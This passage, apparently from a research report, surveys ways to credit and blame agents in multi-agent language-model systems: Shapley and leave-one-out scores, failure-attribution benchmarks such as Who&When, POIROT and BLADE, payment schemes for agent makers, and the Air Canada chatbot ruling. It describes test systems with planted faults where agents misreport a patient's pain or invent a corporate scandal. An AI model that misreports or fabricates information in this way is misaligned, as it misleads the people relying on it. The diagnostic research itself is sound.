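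This difference would matter in a negotiation over the rules agent's fee. Removing the agent lowers the tax team's score by 0.6, which is the value of having a rules agent at all. If a rival product would bring the team's score to 0.85 instead of 0.9, this one adds only 0.05 more than its rival. Both figures are correct, but the supplier would quote 0.6 and the customer would quote 0.05.

Imagined removal is by far the cheapest of the four methods. For PlanCraft, judging every coalition in all four arrangements cost about $27, compared with $705 for running them. But the judges' predictions differed from the real results in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases, mostly because the judges predicted that a smaller team would succeed when it failed. GPT-5.4 predicted no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Asking the judge to criticise its own prediction, or taking a vote among three predictions, did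 not solve the problem.

The judges did much better when one agent's role was obvious. When the programming agents worked separately, the judges correctly predicted that a team without its coder would almost always fail. A judge may therefore be able to identify an agent the team can't work without, but it is poor at dividing credit among the others.

### What each method costs

Calculating Shapley values requires testing every coalition of agents except the empty one, which means 7 tests for three agents, 63 for six and 1,023 for ten. Leave-one-out needs only one test per agent and one of the full team, or 4, 7 and 11 tests for the same team sizes. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, Shapley values took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. On BrowseComp-Plus, the most expensive benchmark, calculating Shapley values by removal cost about $4,165 for 100 questions in four arrangements.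 That is roughly $10 per question in each arrangement, which is too much for an assistant to spend on explaining an ordinary reply.

Leave-one-out, which takes less computation, usually ranked the agents in a similar order to Shapley values. Rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on how the researchers changed the agents. Two variants of the Shapley value, which account for groups among the agents and for who can communicate with whom, produced rankings even closer to those from Shapley values. When Lu and colleagues used the rankings to decide which agents to change first, the average success rate was only 0.4 percentage points lower with leave-one-out than with Shapley values.

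Leave-one-out fails when agents duplicate each other. The WorkBench team had two identical specialists for customer records and email, and removing one changed little because the other took over. When that team had no lead agent, the correlation between the two rankings fell as low as 0.10. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* gives the extreme case, in which three agents each supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero, since the other two would still earn the 14 points, while the Shapley value gives each 4.67.

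A score of zero is right for a developer who wants to know whether she can drop one of the three agents. But it would seriously mislead a developer who took it to mean she could drop all three, and it would be unfair to the agents' makers.

### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

An agent's score also depends on how the developer defines success. Lu and colleagues studied MDTeamGPT, a medical system in which one agent triages the patient, specialist doctors discuss the case, a lead physician summarises the discussion, and reviewers check the reasoning and the result's safety. They replaced the model behind one agent at a time and measured the effect on 100 diagnostic questions and 200 medical ethics questions.

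The two rankings of the agents were nearly opposite. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point and the ethics score by 8 points, so the original model helped with both. Replacing the specialists' model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 6 points. When Lu and colleagues then replaced the models of the specialists, the triage agent and the reviewer of the reasoning, the ethics score rose by 4 points and accuracy stayed the same. When they removed three agents instead, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points.

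These question sets are small, and a single diagnostic question counts for a whole percentage point. The pattern is still plausible, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to show one figure per agent. A hospital that saw only the accuracy scores would have no reason to look for a replacement for the specialists' model. A tax assistant could have the same problem if one specialist made its answers more accurate but also made it more likely to recommend aggressive tax schemes.

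### Following the content through one run

The methods so far need many runs of the same tasks. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes calculating scores from a single run. A language model reads the saved messages, splits them into separate statements, and notes whether an agent introduced each statement, passed it on, or derived it from earlier ones. A program then starts from the parts of the answer that earn points and works backwards to the smallest groups of agents that were enough to produce them. It divides the points among those agents using the Shapley method.

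In the paper's medical example, agent A extracts a patient's details and symptoms. Agent B uses them to diagnose a heart attack and halves the dose of one drug because the patient weighs only 50 kg. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis straight from the original notes. Agent D combines the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription.

The diagnosis is worth 10 points, and either A and B together or C alone could have supplied it. C gets 6.67 of these points because it needed no help, and A and B get 1.67 each. The prescription is worth 20 points, which A, B and D share equally because A and B are needed for the dose and D is needed to write it. C gets nothing for the prescription, because A and B can supply the diagnosis without it. The totals are 8.33 each for A and B, and 6.67 each for C and D.

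The same method would work on a correct version of the tax answer. Suppose the £3,000 allowance and the £13,680 of tax are worth six points each. The rules agent found the allowance and the lead agent put it in the reply, so they get three points each for it. The tax figure also needed the calculator, so all three agents get two points each for it. In total, the lead agent and the rules agent get five points each and the calculator gets two. The lead agent's ordinary Shapley value, however, was twice the rules agent's. The results differ because the single-run method credits agents for the content they handled, without measuring what the lead agent could have done alone.

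In a test on 50 medical questions with three agents, the method's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out. The method needed about 14 model calls per question, while the exact calculation needed 96. However, the test suited the method because the agents worked on separate parts of each question, a program simply joined their outputs, and the researchers left out any scoring item on which their judge contradicted itself.

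Some of the analyser's mistakes were serious. In one case, two agents attributed a traveller's ulcers to leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sandflies. The scoring guide called for leishmaniasis to be given as a possibility, but one agent stated it as a fact, so the system did not count that agent's statement and gave the other agent all the credit.

To test the links, the researchers deleted the statements on which another statement supposedly depended and ran the agent again. The dependent statement disappeared as predicted for 149 of 160 links. When the researchers used four other models as the analyser, the rankings of the agents stayed close to the original, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. But for three of those models, only 6% to 10% of the links matched, partly because one model may record as a single step what another splits into two. This may not matter to a developer who wants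 the ranking, but a user who asks why the rules agent got five points would see a different explanation depending on which model analysed the log.

An agent with a low score can still do harm. The paper describes agents that add little content but are placed where a mistake can ruin the whole answer. In the tax example, the lead agent might only copy a figure from a table, but copying the wrong one would spoil everything that follows.

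### Comparing several runs of the same request

*CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) also uses a language model as a judge, but gives it real alternatives to compare. The system runs the same request several times with different prompts for each agent. The judge then compares the runs in groups of three, using every agent's output and the final scores, and rates each agent's contribution to each run from −1 to +1. The ratings don't have to add up to a particular total. The system averages them over many requests and uses the averages to write better prompts for each agent.

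With these prompts, a programming team solved 42% of its tasks, up from 6%, while the better of two rival methods reached 23%. A team working on school mathematics improved from 59% to 82%, compared with 70% for the better rival. On questions that required several searches, the method reached 12%, slightly behind the better rival, but the gap was well within the variation between runs.

The ratings seem to have helped. When Zehle gave every agent the team's overall score instead of its own rating, accuracy in mathematics was 13.4 percentage points lower after the same number of steps. It was still 4.4 points lower when this simpler version could spend the money saved on extra steps. This shows that the ratings are useful for improving prompts, but they could be useful without each being accurate. Zehle did not compare them with the effect of actually removing an agent.

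In the mathematics team, three agents had the same job, solving the problem, and another agent combined their answers. The first solver's ratings were almost unrelated to the team's score, while the third solver's were the most closely related of the three. Zehle suspects that the combining agent paid more attention to the answers it read last. If so, the ratings would describe this team correctly, and a developer could use them to fix the combining agent. But if the three solvers came from different companies, paying the companies by these ratings would reward whichever one's solver was last in the list.

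Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure something narrower, the worth of one message in one recorded run. They restore the run to the point just before the message, ask the same agent for alternative messages, and let the rest of the team finish the job several times from each:

credit for a message = average result after this message − average result after the alternatives

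Suppose the rules agent labels its £3,000 figure with the tax year, and the assistant then gives the right answer in 95% of the continuations. The assistant gives the right answer in 75% of the continuations after the alternative messages, which mostly lack the label. The credit for the labelled message is therefore 0.20.

Chen and colleagues argue that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not the value of what it wrote, however many times the test is run. Their own measure does not capture the value of an agent's presence. If the rules agent always sent the labelled figure, the alternative messages used for comparison would be just as good, and its credit would be zero even if the team relied on it heavily. That is reasonable for training, where the aim is to find out which messages to encourage, but it would be an absurd basis for pay.

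In a test with two agents, rankings based on four continuations per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough measurement. The correlation was 0.29 for a model trained to predict the results without running the continuations. The replay is exact only if the log holds everything that affects the rest of the run, or if the developer can resample the random parts. If the rules agent reads a live web page and the log doesn't include a copy, the page may have changed before the replay, and Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee in that case.

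### Paying the makers of agents

Payment by contribution already exists for web sources. Nolan (2026) reported in May that Parallel Web Systems was launching Index, a service that pays publishers and other content owners when AI agents use their work. Parallel calculates each payment by estimating the source's Shapley value at the moment an agent does its task, so content that is hard to replace earns more. The same principle could apply to the makers of specialist agents.

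People like the Shapley value for this purpose because the shares add up to the budget. If a provider has £9 to share among the makers of the tax team's agents, the lead agent's maker gets £5, the rules agent's maker £2.50 and the calculator's maker £1.50. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that instead pays each contributor the budget multiplied by its leave-one-out score and divided by the team's value. Here it would pay £9, £6 and £4, a total of £19. The rule stays within budget only if each extra contributor adds less as the team grows. That is a fair assumption for videos on a platform that already has many similar ones, but it is false for agents that need each other, such as a rules agent that adds 0.3 without the calculator and 0.6 with it.

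Anagnostides and colleagues study the case where each additional contributor adds less than the last, and where contributors have private costs and take part only if the payment covers them. They find that the leave-one-out rule always has a stable outcome, in which nobody gains by joining or leaving, while Shapley payments may have none. The practical harm may be limited, because if the contributors learn from experience and each one's costs are small compared with the budget, both rules secure at least about half of the best result the platform could have bought.

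Shapley payments also reward companies for entering copies of their agents. If two companies offer identical agents, each gets half of the money. If one of them enters a second copy under another name, it owns two of the three agents and collects two-thirds. The leave-one-out rule doesn't reward this, because it pays identical agents nothing, but the honest company gets nothing either. A provider would have to detect copies before calculating any payments.

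The provider also has to decide what counts as a contribution, and this affects how the money is divided. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) proposes a market that pays publishers for blocks of an AI answer, and analyses several rules for sharing the money. Suppose a tax answer has two blocks, one on the allowance and one on the rate. A government page supports both, and a newspaper article supports only the rate. The money is divided by Shapley value. If each block is worth the same on its own, the page earns 75% and the article 25%. If only a fully supported answer has value, the page earns everything, because it could have supported the answer alone.

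Whether the lead agent gets a share matters just as much. If it counts as a contributor, the two specialists' makers receive £4 of the £9 between them. If the provider treats it as fixed, they receive £7. The provider usually builds or chooses the lead agent, so it has an interest in counting it as a contributor. The provider would probably also run the tests and decide which answers count as right. A supplier would be unwise to accept payment by Shapley value without a contract that settles these matters and lets it check the results.

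Costs are easier to include. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes subtracting what each agent costs to run before calculating its credit, so that an expensive agent doesn't get full credit for a good result. If running the calculator cost the equivalent of 0.05, its credit would fall from 0.15 to 0.10. The proposal also uses the scores to find agents that regularly benefit from other agents' work while contributing little themselves.

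*Shapley-Coop* (2025) instead has self-interested agents negotiate their rewards among themselves, using the Shapley value as a guide, partly because the value is difficult to measure directly. But the agents then have to estimate their own contributions, and the judges in Lu and colleagues' experiments were bad at this kind of estimate even though they had nothing to gain.

A fixed price per call avoids all of this. It pays a supplier whether or not the call was useful, but the provider can correct that by switching to a better supplier.

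### Why an average cannot explain one answer

The evidence is strongest for using the scores to improve a system, as Lu and colleagues intended. On WorkBench, removing the agent whose removal had looked most helpful raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by about a quarter. However, the score has to measure the kind of change being planned. When the team could improve only one agent's prompt, choosing the agent by the effect of a better prompt led to 48.0% success across the benchmarks, compared with 44.2% when choosing by the effect of removal.

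A developer needs averages for such decisions because her changes will affect all future requests. The flat owner, however, wants to know about the one answer they received.

The rules agent's leave-one-out score is 0.6 because the full team answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, but only 30 without that agent. The agent might fix 60 answers and spoil none, or it might fix 65 and spoil five that the lead agent and the calculator would have got right without it. The score is 0.6 in both cases. If the flat owner's £12,300 came from an old page that the rules agent found, her answer could be one of those five. A label that gave the agent's contribution as 0.6 would then present the source of the error as the most valuable specialist in the team.

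The average also depends on the questions in the test and on the other agents. A rules agent will look less useful on questions that the lead agent can answer from memory. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that an agent's contribution on a mathematics benchmark could vary substantially with the size of the models, and that in some pairs the agent that wrote the solution did better without its partner. If the assistant's maker switched to a stronger lead agent, they would have to measure each agent's contribution again.

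A developer could run the flat owner's question many times with different coalitions of agents. This would give a probability for her question, unaffected by other people's questions. But language models vary from run to run, so the result would describe what usually happens when someone asks this question. She acted on a single run, in which the lead agent may have done something it does only once in twenty attempts.

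The two methods that work on a recorded run come closer, because they examine the messages that led to her answer. A developer who wants to know which agent made the mistake can start with these methods, although finding a fault is a separate problem with its own techniques.

Neither method needs to give the flat owner a number, because she has no way to check a score of five out of twelve for the rules agent or decide what to do about it. A log good enough to produce that score can also supply the tax year of the allowance, which she can check.

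## Finding the agent whose mistake spoiled the answer

Contribution scores describe how useful an agent usually is. After a wrong answer, a developer needs to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. On the best-known test, the leading programs now identify the right agent in roughly two cases out of three. They identify the right step in about half of the short runs and a third of the long ones.

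### A collection of 184 failures

That test is Who&When, which the watermark researchers also used. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built it for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) from 184 runs in which a team of agents failed to answer a real-world question. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team for that question, and each log has at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a ready-made team of five agents, and their logs average about 50 steps. Each entry contains the question, the agents' whole conversation, and a note in which human experts name the agent at fault, the step where it made the mistake, and the reason.

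The experts looked for the decisive error. Suppose someone corrects one step, leaves everything before it unchanged, and lets the later steps follow properly from the correction. If the run would then have succeeded, that step was decisive. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one:

step t is decisive if Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

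Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels. Each took a third of the logs and marked the 15% to 30% of cases they were unsure about. They discussed those cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's work.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of getting a language model to do the same job:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning, decides after each step whether it contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
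- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then sees only that half, and so on until one step is left.

Reading the whole log at once was the most accurate way to find the agent at fault, at 53.5% on average, while going step by step was the most accurate way to find the step where the mistake happened, at 14.2%. A model that reads the whole log can miss one bad step if the log is long, and a model that stops early has no information about how the run turned out.

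These results were weak. On the short logs, reading the whole log at once found the right step less often than picking one at random. On the long logs, the best method found 9% of the decisive steps. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step, without reading anything, would have found 12%.

The methods were more useful for spotting patterns. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. A developer can use that finding even if many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

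### POIROT: asking each agent separately

The original methods rely on one outside judge, which has to understand every agent's job and take in the whole log. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, had the agents investigate their own failure instead. The full procedure has five phases:

1. A language model lists every component where the fault could lie, including agents, software, equipment and people.
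2. Each agent reviews its part in the run and reports on its own conduct, on what it noticed about the others, and on any suspects.
3. The agents read one another's reports and ask one another questions.
4. Each agent votes privately for one component, several or none.
5. A program adds up the votes.

The researchers tested this on 121 of the short Who&When runs and on two systems of their own, in which they planted faults. One was a simulated clinic where children practise walking with a robot. In one of its faults, the doctor agent misreports how much pain the patient is in. The other was a trading firm with twelve agents, where a news analyst might invent a corporate scandal. The procedure worked best without the third phase, so that agents voted after writing their own reports but before seeing anyone else's. The ranges cover three language models:

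| Test | Right verdicts, one outside judge | Right verdicts, agents voting separately |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | 31–41% | 48–55% |
| Clinic | 13–32% | 31–63% |
| Trading firm | 33–54% | 67–85% |

Separate voting did better with every model on every test, although one of the nine differences could be due to chance. The comparison somewhat favored separate voting because its final tally always listed as many culprits as there really were, a number a developer would not know in advance. The outside judge could name too many or none. Separate voting also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens.

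Discussion hurt accuracy most in the trading firm. Its data feed contained financial results dated later than the day of the simulated trade. This was harmless, but most agents mentioned it in their reports. When they voted separately, they still usually named the agent at fault. After reading one another's reports, many kept that agent in their vote but added the Fundamentals Analyst, which had used the misdated results. With DeepSeek's model, right verdicts fell from 85% to 36%, and questioning one another brought accuracy back up only to 67%. Unanimous votes rose from none to 55% after the agents read one another's reports, so a unanimous verdict reached after discussion is poor evidence.

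Self-review also has a limit in the tax example. The rules agent could report its mistake only if it detected that its page was out of date, which it failed to do the first time.

### BLADE: checking how each agent used its information

A log can show where information came from without showing which agent got it wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a question about which US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A piece of code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. Tracing that answer to its source leads to the code, which was correct.

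BLADE therefore checks what each agent did with the information it received. All of its judgements come from Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Jev first estimates which earlier steps each step depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. For each step it then takes the one or two likeliest sources and chooses among nine descriptions of how the step used them, which fall into three groups:

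- No fault found: the agent used the source faithfully, did not really use it, or left too little evidence to tell.
- New error: the agent misread the source, adopted it without verification, applied it where it did not apply, or made a fresh mistake while correcting an old one.
- Existing error: the agent passed on a mistake that was already there, or repaired it.

Finally, Jev rereads the whole run alongside these findings and picks the decisive step. It can pick a step with no finding against it, since a local mistake may not have affected the result.

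Suppose the rules agent took the £12,300 from an old web page. BLADE could find that the rules agent used information that did not apply to this year, that the lead agent accepted the figure without checking it, and that the calculator passed on an existing error. These findings describe what happened much better than one agent's name would, but BLADE's last step still reduces them to one name.

The table compares BLADE with earlier results on Who&When. It includes the method from *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which first shortlists suspicious steps, such as repeated commands or actions outside an agent's role, and then rereads the log using that shortlist. None of the methods had access to the correct answer to the question.

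| Method and model | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| All at once, GPT-4o (2025) | 51% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
| Shortlist first, GPT-4o | 68% | 63% | 33% | 28% |
| All at once, Jev | 64% | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| BLADE, Jev | 67% | 59% | 54% | 31% |

Most of the improvement in finding the mistaken step came with Jev and its multiple-choice format. With Jev, the accuracy of the simplest method from 2025 rose from 14% to 50% on the short runs. BLADE's checks raised the number of correctly identified steps by five among 126 short runs and by four among 58 long ones. Plain binary search with Jev did as well as BLADE on the long runs.

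The checks seem to help beyond showing which steps depended on which. Giving Jev only those dependencies produced mixed results, but adding the findings about how agents used their sources raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues tried it. They estimate that BLADE cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs in their experiments, which makes it cheap enough to run on every failure.

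### Harder tests and disputed answers

BLADE scored much higher on the Magentic-One runs in a newer test, Who&When Pro, finding the right step in 81% of them. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each of the test's 12,326 failures began as a successful run and was kept only if an inserted error made it fail. The agent at fault is therefore known, but planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. In the Magentic-One runs, BLADE found a new error in 70% of its checks on the step with the planted error, compared with 4% of its checks on earlier steps. In the original Who&When, where the failures arose naturally, only 12% of the decisions BLADE flagged were decisive.

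Planted errors can also leave traces that make them detectable without good judgement. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the planted step was the only one whose text differed from the system's own record of instructions. Guo and colleagues removed that record before testing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports other such traces in Who&When Pro and shows that a simple predictor can match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps.

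Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, made the test more realistic by recording what each agent received as well as what it produced. With these fuller logs of 220 failures, a program found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the program rerun parts of the task raised the figure for steps only to 33%. The paper also estimates that at least 21% of the original Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone. In the tax example, the missing input might be the lead agent's request for the wrong year.

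Experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure, even when they have the full log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to work separately on 289 runs and mark every step that had helped to cause a failure. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another saw nothing wrong with writing code first. The paper concludes that tests with a single right answer often mark reasonable verdicts as wrong, and it found that models did much better when they could offer several. Several answers are useful to developers, who can investigate more than one possible cause. They don't help anyone who has to blame a single agent, because more accurate programs can't settle a question on which competent people disagree.

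Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service tasks to find the action after which success was no longer possible. They found one in only 66 cases, or 11%. In the others, the agent had given up while the customer's goal could still have been met. The share with such an action ranged from 0% to 87% across tests, so 11% does not describe agents in general.

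### Who was at fault for the outdated allowance

Suppose again that the rules agent took the £12,300 from an old page, and that the lead agent put it in the reply without checking its date. Either agent could have prevented the wrong answer. Under the Who&When definition, both steps are decisive, and the rules agent gets all the blame because its step came earlier.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* would often lead to the opposite conclusion. If a later agent was explicitly assigned to catch such errors and missed one, that agent is at fault, because the run could still have been saved until then. The lead agent would therefore be at fault if its instructions told it to check dates, and the rules agent if they did not.

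Under this rule, the verdict depends on whether a developer told the lead agent to check anything. If no one did, all the blame goes back to the rules agent, although the person who designed the system without a check surely deserves some of it. Most of these tests can't assign blame to the designer, because their answers can include only an agent and a step.

*VerifyMAS* (2026) tells its judge not to blame an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless its own action also contributed to the mistake. The judge can name several agents or none. If the lead agent had asked for the 2022 to 2023 allowance, the rules agent would have answered correctly and would not be to blame. With the old page, both agents contributed to the mistake.

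Sometimes no single agent is to blame. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions and that investigators can attribute only to the whole group of agents.

The fairest account of the tax error describes what each agent did wrong. The rules agent introduced the outdated figure, and the lead agent missed a chance to catch it. A developer needs to know about both mistakes because they need different fixes. The rules agent should return the tax year with every allowance, and the lead agent should compare that year with the user's question. Splitting the fault into 60% and 40% wouldn't help the developer make these fixes, and none of these methods gives a sound basis for such figures.

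### Why blame is not negative credit

Blame can't be calculated simply as negative credit, as Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) explain in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*. A failed run leaves no credit to share, so the agents' Shapley values must add up to zero. When no combination of the three tax agents could have answered correctly, each gets exactly zero, so the calculator that did its sum properly gets the same score as the agent that supplied the wrong figure.

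An agent can even earn credit for a run in which it made a mistake. Suppose the lead agent and the calculator would have answered correctly without the rules agent, and every other combination would have failed. The rules agent then gets −1/3, and the other two get +1/6 each, even though the lead agent failed to check the allowance.

Yang and colleagues therefore derive training signals differently from successes and failures. After a success, they divide the reward among the agents by Shapley value, then split each agent's share among its messages. After a failure, they find the first message that led the run towards the failure and pair it with a better alternative, so that training favours the alternative. They judge later messages by whether they tried to correct the error. If the calculator had sent a warning that the allowance and the rate came from different tax years, that message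 would count in its favour even if the lead agent did not act on it.

The scheme is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments. Its binary search for the first error may also be unreliable, because the method depends on a run that goes wrong staying wrong, and according to the paper, later agents will repair some errors.

To blame an agent, someone also has to decide what it should have done, which isn't necessary for giving credit and can't be read from a log. The calculator helped produce the £11,448 as measured by a contribution score, because there would have been no figure without it. But it isn't to blame, because its job was to multiply correctly and it did.

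### What these error rates mean for naming a culprit

Suppose an assistant told users which agent had spoiled an answer, and was right two times in three. Out of 100 users with wrong answers, about 33 would be told the wrong agent, and they would have no way to know.

The assistant would also have to detect that the answer was wrong. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that checks for unusual patterns inside the model and set it to raise a false alarm on 10% of good runs. At that setting, only one alert in four concerns a real failure if 5% of all runs fail, and about one in 17 if 1% fail. If both sets of figures held for the tax assistant and 5% of its answers were wrong, only about one notice in six would name the right agent for a real mistake.

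Like a contribution score, the two-thirds figure is an average over many cases, so it may not meet a court's "more likely than not" standard in a particular dispute, even though somebody has usually established by then that the answer was wrong. The mistakes also follow patterns. In the trading firm, the single outside judge wrongly named the Fundamentals Analyst in 146 of 255 trials where another component was at fault. In the clinic, it correctly identified faults involving the doctor, the first agent in the process, in only 3 of 180 trials, and usually blamed a later agent or nobody. A supplier could therefore lose repeated disputes because the judge tends to blame its agent wrongly.

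*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that weak attribution can turn a complete trace into "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation". The danger is greatest when the verdict looks technical and its readers can't test it.

Developers can use the same programs with much less risk. If the first agent a program names didn't make the mistake, they have lost a few minutes and can check the next one. An investigator preparing for a dispute could also use the program's finding as a lead and check it against the log. Rerunning the task with £3,000 in place of £12,300 would show whether the rest of the system worked. The old page's address in the log would be better evidence than the program's finding, because the supplier can open the page and contest what it shows.

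## Air Canada's chatbot and who answers in law

Companies need evidence such as that old web page when they argue over which of them should pay for a mistake, but a customer can often win without it. In the best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, a customer won a small claim against Air Canada even though the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of system its chatbot was.

### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

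Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), customers who had already travelled could still get the lower fare if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the journey.

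Moffatt bought a ticket each way at the ordinary price and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. They could not settle the dispute, so Moffatt took it to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The phrase "separate legal entity" is therefore his reading of the defence, though people often quote it as the airline's own. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website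 and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not, and should not have to check one against the other. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy.

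Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. To win, a customer must show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88, so two slips in the arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

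The airline used attribution as an excuse in both of its main defences. The attributions were accurate, since the chatbot gave the wrong information and the correct information was on the linked page. Rivers held that this made no difference to what the airline owed its customer.

The ruling has little authority beyond its own facts. Five days after it was issued, Hedley (2024) told other lawyers in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee presented the airline's case. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might do better. But lawyers still turn to the case, and the New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions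 mount* describes its use in a discussion of English law.

### When the faulty part belongs to another company

Suppose one company sells the tax assistant and another makes its rules agent. The flat owner may have a claim against the company whose assistant she used. If that company has to pay her, it may have a claim against the rules agent's maker. Lawyers call this second claim recourse or contribution.

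A hospital example shows how English law separates the two claims. It comes from a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, published on 7 July 2026 according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind the courts. In the example, as summarised by Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, but it can then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 Act.

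The patient has to show that the tool was defective and caused the harm. When the trust then claims against the developer, it has to account for all their dealings, including whether its own staff set up the tool badly. Only this second claim requires anyone to separate the trust's part from the developer's.

The trust is in this position because it owes its patients a duty that it cannot pass on to a contractor. Such duties are rare, and a company that answers tax questions almost certainly does not owe one. The flat owner would have to rely on ordinary negligence or a contract, and the company could reply that it had chosen a reputable rules agent and tested it carefully. Attribution can therefore be relevant to her claim too, but as part of the company's defence, which the company is best able to prove because it holds the log.

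Her case would also be weaker than Moffatt's because Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, while a general assistant describes government rules. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain that an organisation may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf or suggests the output is accurate. They advise companies to warn users the output may be wrong. A clear warning beside the £11,448 would probably help the company more than naming the rules agent would.

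The missing £2,232 is not necessarily her loss either. Under the tribunal's rule, damages should put the customer where they would have been without the wrong statement, and with the right allowance she would still have owed £13,680 on the sale. She could claim for any penalty or interest the wrong answer caused, or for the cost of selling if she can prove she would otherwise have kept the flat.

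Suppose she shows that the answer caused a £200 penalty, and a court orders the assistant's company to pay it. She gets the same £200 whatever the log contains, but the company's claim against its supplier could vary a great deal:

| What the log shows | Likely claim against the rules agent's maker |
|---|---|
| The lead agent asked for the 2022 to 2023 allowance, and the rules agent supplied it | None |
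| The rules agent took £12,300 from an old page and gave no tax year, and the lead agent did not check | Part of the loss |
| The rules agent labelled £12,300 as the allowance for 2026 to 2027 | Most or all of the loss |

Even with a perfect log, it can be hard to say what difference each company made. If either company's fault alone would have produced the £12,300, neither is responsible under a strict test of cause or under the formula in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe a principle that can fill this gap, called material contribution to damage. The Taskforce illustrates it with two plants whose combined waste pushes a river past a pollution limit. Courts have mostly applied the principle to industrial disease and clinical negligence. The flat owner doesn't need to separate the companies' contributions as long as one company answers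 for the whole assistant, because she only has to compare the reply she got with a correct one.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin call contracts the most important legal framework for liability in most commercial supply chains. If the contract caps the liability of the rules agent's maker at one month's fee, the business using the agent will not recover more than that, even with a perfect log.

### Records of what agents ask one another

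The table assumes that somebody kept the lead agent's request and the rules agent's reply. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that most systems with several agents keep no such record. Company X's agent might pass work to Company Y's, which calls Company Z's, and harm might come from the way the three interact. The lead agent may also choose the others while it works, so no person picked that combination.

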